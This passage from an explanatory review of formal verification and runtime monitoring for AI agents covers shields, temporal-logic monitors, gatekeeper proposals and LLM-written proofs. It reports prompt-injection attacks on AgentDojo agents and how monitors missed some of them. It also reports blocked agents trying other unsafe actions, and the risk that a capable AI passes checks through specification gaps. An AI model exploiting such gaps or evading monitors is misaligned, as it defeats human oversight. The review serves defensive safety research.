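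GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these percentages probably understate what current models can do. They also come from planning tasks, which may be easier or harder to translate than safety rules. The gap between GPT-4o's two scores is more worrying, because software catches grammatical errors automatically, but a verifier cannot detect that a formula has the wrong meaning.

For temporal logic, the review reports that leading models write valid formulas more than 90 per cent of the time, but it found no study of open-ended tasks in which the meaning was wrong less than 10 per cent of the time. Some tools reduce these errors by asking the user about ambiguous phrases or by splitting a long requirement into simpler parts. Lin and colleagues' driving system avoided free translation by letting the language model choose only among fixed manoeuvres, each of which had a prepared formula.

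### How well monitors work

Methods for enforcing rules, once they are written, are comparatively well developed. The review describes AgentSpec, a small language in which engineers write rules for when and how to intervene. AgentSpec prevented more than 90 per cent of unsafe executions by agents that write code and all hazardous actions by simulated robots, with milliseconds of overhead per rule.

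Agent-C repairs calls instead of only blocking them. It translates rules about sequences of actions into logic and runs a solver while the model is writing a tool call, so the model can only complete a call that obeys the rules. On retail and airline tasks, the share of GPT-5's behaviour that obeyed the rules rose from 83.7 to 100 per cent, and its score for completing tasks rose from 66.1 to 70.6 per cent.

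ProbGuard comes closest to the probabilistic shields described earlier. It uses recorded runs to build a Markov chain, a model of how likely each state is to lead to each other state, and then estimates how likely the current run is to break a rule. For example, if 30 of 100 earlier runs that reached a certain state went on to break a rule, the estimate for that state is 30 per cent. ProbGuard can then intervene before a rule is broken. In simulated driving, it gave warnings up to 15.84 seconds ahead without false alarms.

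With household agents, ProbGuard reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37 per cent, and the agents still completed 80.4 per cent of their tasks. That is a substantial improvement, but about a third of the unsafe behaviour remained, which would be unacceptable if it included leaving a stove on. Its estimates also depend on recordings from the same kind of setting, and an agent may behave differently after moving to a new kitchen or receiving an updated language model.

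### Safe actions and unfinished tasks

A shielded agent can be safe but useless, like a cart that never moves. The clearest evidence in the review comes from a study on τ-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which the agent has to follow written policies. The shield blocked up to 94 per cent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agent completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks correctly without breaking any rule.

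According to Dantas and colleagues, the blocked agents rarely switched to a safe way of doing the task. They tried other unsafe actions instead, and often got stuck in a loop of refusals. Repeated attempts also make an imperfect shield more likely to miss an unsafe action. If a shield has a 94 per cent chance of catching each unsafe action, and its errors are independent, it has only about a 54 per cent chance of catching ten out of ten.

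However, this is a single study of two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on one benchmark. Small models probably fail many of these tasks even without a shield, so the 5 per cent figure is a poor guide to what a stronger agent would achieve. Results from two other benchmarks fit the general pattern. On one, the best agent completed fewer than 40 per cent of its tasks while respecting every safety constraint. On the other, an agent designed for safety did much better than ordinary agents on the same tasks, so the problem isn't inevitable.

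Agent-C's results suggest why. It gives the agent an allowed alternative, so the task can continue, whereas a plain refusal leaves the agent to work out what to do next. One possible reason agents are bad at this, according to the review, is that refusals are rare in their training data. A refusal then puts the model in an unfamiliar situation, where it is more likely to make mistakes, and those mistakes lead to still less familiar situations. An agent with an error rate of ε per step makes about Tε mistakes in T familiar steps, but the total can grow in proportion to T²ε if errors compound. With an error rate of 1 per cent and 20 steps, that is 0.2 mistakes without compounding and as many as 4 with it, ignoring constants.

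None of the 38 studies tested this explanation. If it is right, training agents with the shield switched on would remedy the problem, as researchers already do in reinforcement learning. VIPER trains its trees on their own episodes for a similar reason.

Dantas and colleagues graded how much confidence readers should have in nine of the field's main claims. Seven received the lowest grade, "very low", meaning the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. These seven include the translation scores on Planetarium, the perfect rule-following with Agent-C and AgentSpec, ProbGuard's early warnings and the τ-Bench result. Most rest on a single study in a narrow setting. The other two claims, graded "moderate", are that models usually write grammatically valid temporal logic and that none of 16 agents scored above 60 per cent on a safety benchmark with 2,000 test cases.

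Even these grades may be too high. The reviewers started each claim at "high" and marked it down for specific weaknesses, although the grading system normally starts observational evidence at "low". Also, only one person originally screened the studies, and when the team repeated the search in September 2026, it found ten apparently eligible studies that the first search had missed.

### Replaying recorded attacks

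Kekatos and colleagues tested whether a few general rules could detect attacks on agents. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle banking, travel, Slack messages and office work while reading material that sometimes contains instructions planted by an attacker. The team did not run any agents. They took recordings of GPT-4o from the tens of thousands of runs that AgentDojo's developers had published, and fed them into MonPoly, an existing monitor for temporal logic.

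They wrote five rules, each requiring approval before one kind of risky action: deleting things, switching off protections, making payments, sending data out, and changing settings or operating devices. The payment and deletion rules therefore have the same form as the electricity bill example.

| AgentDojo tasks | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
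| Travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| All four kinds | 70.1% | 29.3% |

The monitor flagged 29.3 per cent of harmless runs, a rate that Kekatos and colleagues say is unsuitable for automatic blocking. The figure is also uncertain because there were only 123 harmless runs. The rate is high mainly because the recordings contain no approvals, so the rule "no payment without approval" becomes "no payment" and the monitor flags almost every legitimate banking task. A simple list of forbidden verbs would have given the same results.

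The study is therefore weak evidence about agents whose software records confirmations properly. With proper records, the payment rule would flag only unconfirmed payments, and how often it interrupted legitimate work would depend on how often the agent failed to ask for confirmation. The team proposes a standard twelve-field record so that future benchmarks can test rules that depend on history.

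Timing matters as well. In 52.4 per cent of the successful attacks, a rule was broken before the final harmful action, usually by a single step. In another 17.7 per cent it was broken at that action, and in 29.9 per cent the monitor found nothing. A live shield would have to stop the flagged action, and the agent might then behave differently, which recordings can't show. (LlamaFirewall, a set of filters that Meta uses without formal guarantees, reduced the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo to 1.75 per cent, according to Dantas and colleagues. The two studies measured different things, so this doesn't show that informal filters work better.)

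In the study, the logic was right, but the software that turned tool calls into events gave it the wrong input, a problem that better logic can't solve. The software decided what each tool did by looking for words in its name, and it treated "ack", short for "acknowledge", as a sign of approval. Those letters also appear in "Slack", so it misclassified some unrelated tools. It also misclassified some tools that only read data. After the team corrected both errors, the share of attacks flagged rose from 61.6 to 70.1 per cent.

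### Guaranteed safe AI

Monitors of this kind enforce individual rules. A more ambitious proposal would require a guarantee about the effects of whatever a powerful AI system produces. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define such a guarantee by three components:

- A world model describes how the system's outputs affect its environment.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
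- A verifier shows that the system satisfies the specification in the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

The world model should include every future effect that matters to the specification and, where possible, over-approximate those effects. The guarantee for the cart and the wall has much the same parts, but here the system under test could be a general AI.

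Suppose an AI system designs a new controller for a power grid. The AI system would also have to supply a proof that, in an agreed model of the grid, the chance of a blackout stays below a set limit. A small program would check the proof, and the operators would install the controller only if the proof was valid. Supporters call such a check a gatekeeper.

The case for this design is that a proof is easy to check even when it is extremely hard to find. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense in a proof, because the checker will reject it. The operators therefore don't need to trust the AI or understand how it works, and the same check could apply to a far more capable system. Testing can't give the same assurance about very rare disasters. If the AI can also help build the world model, the approach might extend to systems that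 human engineers would never have time to model.

Much of what people want AI to do depends on how other people respond, and nobody has an adequate model of that. A verifier can over-approximate the behavior of other cars because physics limits how fast they can brake and turn. No such limit applies to what someone might do after reading an email. If the model allows any reaction, the verifier has to reject every email because it can't rule out harm. Restricting the model to reasonable reactions makes the guarantee depend on an assumption that nobody can check. Markets, elections and public opinion pose the same problem on a larger scale.

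Harm is also hard to define. A checker can confirm that every price an agent quotes matches the price list, but an accurate quote that leaves out a cancellation fee may still mislead the customer. Adding rules would catch more cases, but the list would never be complete. Incomplete rules are more dangerous when a capable AI is searching for designs that pass the check, since it may find one that passes only because of a gap in the model or the specification. The faulty braking controller in Selvaraj and colleagues' example passed because of such a gap, although nobody had been searching for one.

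Dalrymple and colleagues partly answer the first objection by noting that the world model doesn't have to be complete. The detail it needs depends on the specification and on where the system will be used. A grid controller needs a model of power lines and demand, but not of public opinion. Their definition also allows several world models, or a probability distribution over them, which is useful when experts disagree. Fulton and Platzer's method likewise uses several candidate models.

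A further reply is that AI systems could learn the missing models. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn to predict their environment while building a simpler, symbolic version that a verifier can analyse. The paper cites earlier work in which researchers measured how far such a simplified model departs from the original. The proposal is a research agenda, however, and a model's error on past data doesn't show how it will perform when people react to something new.

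These replies are convincing for systems such as power grids but much less so for a general assistant, because they mostly work by narrowing the task until a reliable model exists. That could still be valuable, because people could use very capable AI for engineering design without trusting it. But it would not make it safe to leave an agent in charge of someone's correspondence.

### What public funding has produced

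The main public test of the idea is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that began in mid-2024 and will end in 2027. Dalrymple led it at first. The original plan, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page, included £18 million for a non-profit organisation to develop specialised machine learning. Other teams would then apply the resulting "gatekeeper AI" to energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications.

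ARIA has since changed most of this plan. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general AI models had improved faster than expected, so the agency decided to improve the mathematical tools these models could use instead of building its own specialised models. It moved the £18 million to that work and later made cybersecurity the main focus for applications.

Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims mainly to make society more resilient, starting with secure software. The thesis sets out plans for a common language for models, a database for proofs, and ways for people to inspect what AI agents produce. It reports no general AI system operating behind a gatekeeper.

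The strongest practical result that Ammann cites comes from HACMS, an older programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. In HACMS, verified software components, such as the small operating-system kernel seL4, withstood sustained attacks by security testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. This is good evidence that verified software can be secure in practice, but the programme involved no learned controller, and the proofs took a great deal of human work.

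Two years is a short time for this kind of research, so the lack of a working gatekeeper isn't strong evidence against the idea. The change of direction is more informative, because the people with the most reason to pursue gatekeepers for energy networks and clinical trials chose to start with software, where the environment is a computer.

### What cheap proofs change

In the same year, AI made proofs about software much faster to produce. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that such proofs used to take experts years. Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a few weeks. The work produced about 180 million lines of proof (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

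The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed large numbers of generated inputs to a program and watch for crashes. The team turned 239 of these tests into theorems. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each theorem states that for every input under 64 megabytes, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude wrote the proofs, and the small core of the Rocq proof assistant checked them. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all. Claude also found and patched bugs, some of which had gone unnoticed for years.

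This project has the same three components as guaranteed safe AI. The world model describes a RISC-V processor, the behaviour of Linux and a fixed amount of memory. It is likely to be accurate because engineers build processors to follow a published instruction set, and no such specification exists for patients or pedestrians. The x86 processors found in most PCs and servers are harder to model, but *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a machine-checked proof that covers the complete run of a Linux program on them. The proof is about the compiled program, so it does not rely on the compiler being correct.

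The specification was also unusually easy to obtain. "The program doesn't crash" means the same thing for every library, and the fuzz tests already defined how to run each one. The proofs don't show that a library gives the right answer, so an image library could pass and still return the wrong picture. They also cover only single-threaded programs, and only the parts of a library that the tests reach.

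For language-model agents, proofs that take little effort are most useful for the ordinary code around the model. An engineer could prove that the payment software never sends money without a matching confirmation, whatever calls it receives. That theorem is about a few functions and a database, so proving it doesn't require modeling the language model or the user. Verified monitors already exist. Kekatos and colleagues used one, whose core had been proved correct, to run their rules for a second benchmark, STAC. It flagged the same 347 of 483 attacks as MonPoly, so errors in the monitor did not limit detection.

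Agents that write software could benefit even more directly, because they could deliver a proof with each program. Kleppmann would prefer such code to handwritten code. Proofs would work well for properties such as "never reads outside its memory", but less well for "does what the customer wanted".

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to the specification, the model and the choice of assumptions. They discuss a developer at Anthropic who asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalise the code of a software kit and got 16 sets of fixes for bugs and timing errors. They welcome this as a way of finding bugs, but point out that it doesn't establish that the code is correct, because the proof covers only the model and the specification, and the AI had written both. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*,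 warns that people mean very different things by "formally verified", and that systems described that way can still have bugs.

In some cases a specification can be generated automatically. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a tool for translating code between two proof assistants, from Rocq to Lean. The tool uses the original code to generate a theorem that any correct translation must satisfy. The same idea could cover many routine software changes where the new version should behave exactly like the old one. But it requires an existing program that does the right thing, and no such program exists for an instruction such as "book me a reasonable hotel".

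The bottleneck has therefore moved to getting the specification right, which is an improvement because people can check a specification more easily than a proof. The proofs for the 123 libraries average about 750,000 lines per theorem, too long for anyone to read, while a person can read a payment rule in a few seconds. Now that proofs take little effort to produce, it is also practical to test a specification in ways that used to take too much work. For example, an AI can try to prove that deliberately faulty versions of the payment software satisfy the rule. If it succeeds for a version that pays twice, the rule needs changing. Ammann's programme is funding similar tools, which would show people edge cases and hidden assumptions before they approve a specification.

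Someone still has to decide what the rule should be. For example, a user who confirms a monthly subscription may or may not have agreed to next year's higher price. An AI that could prove it follows either version of the rule would still have to ask the user which one they meant.
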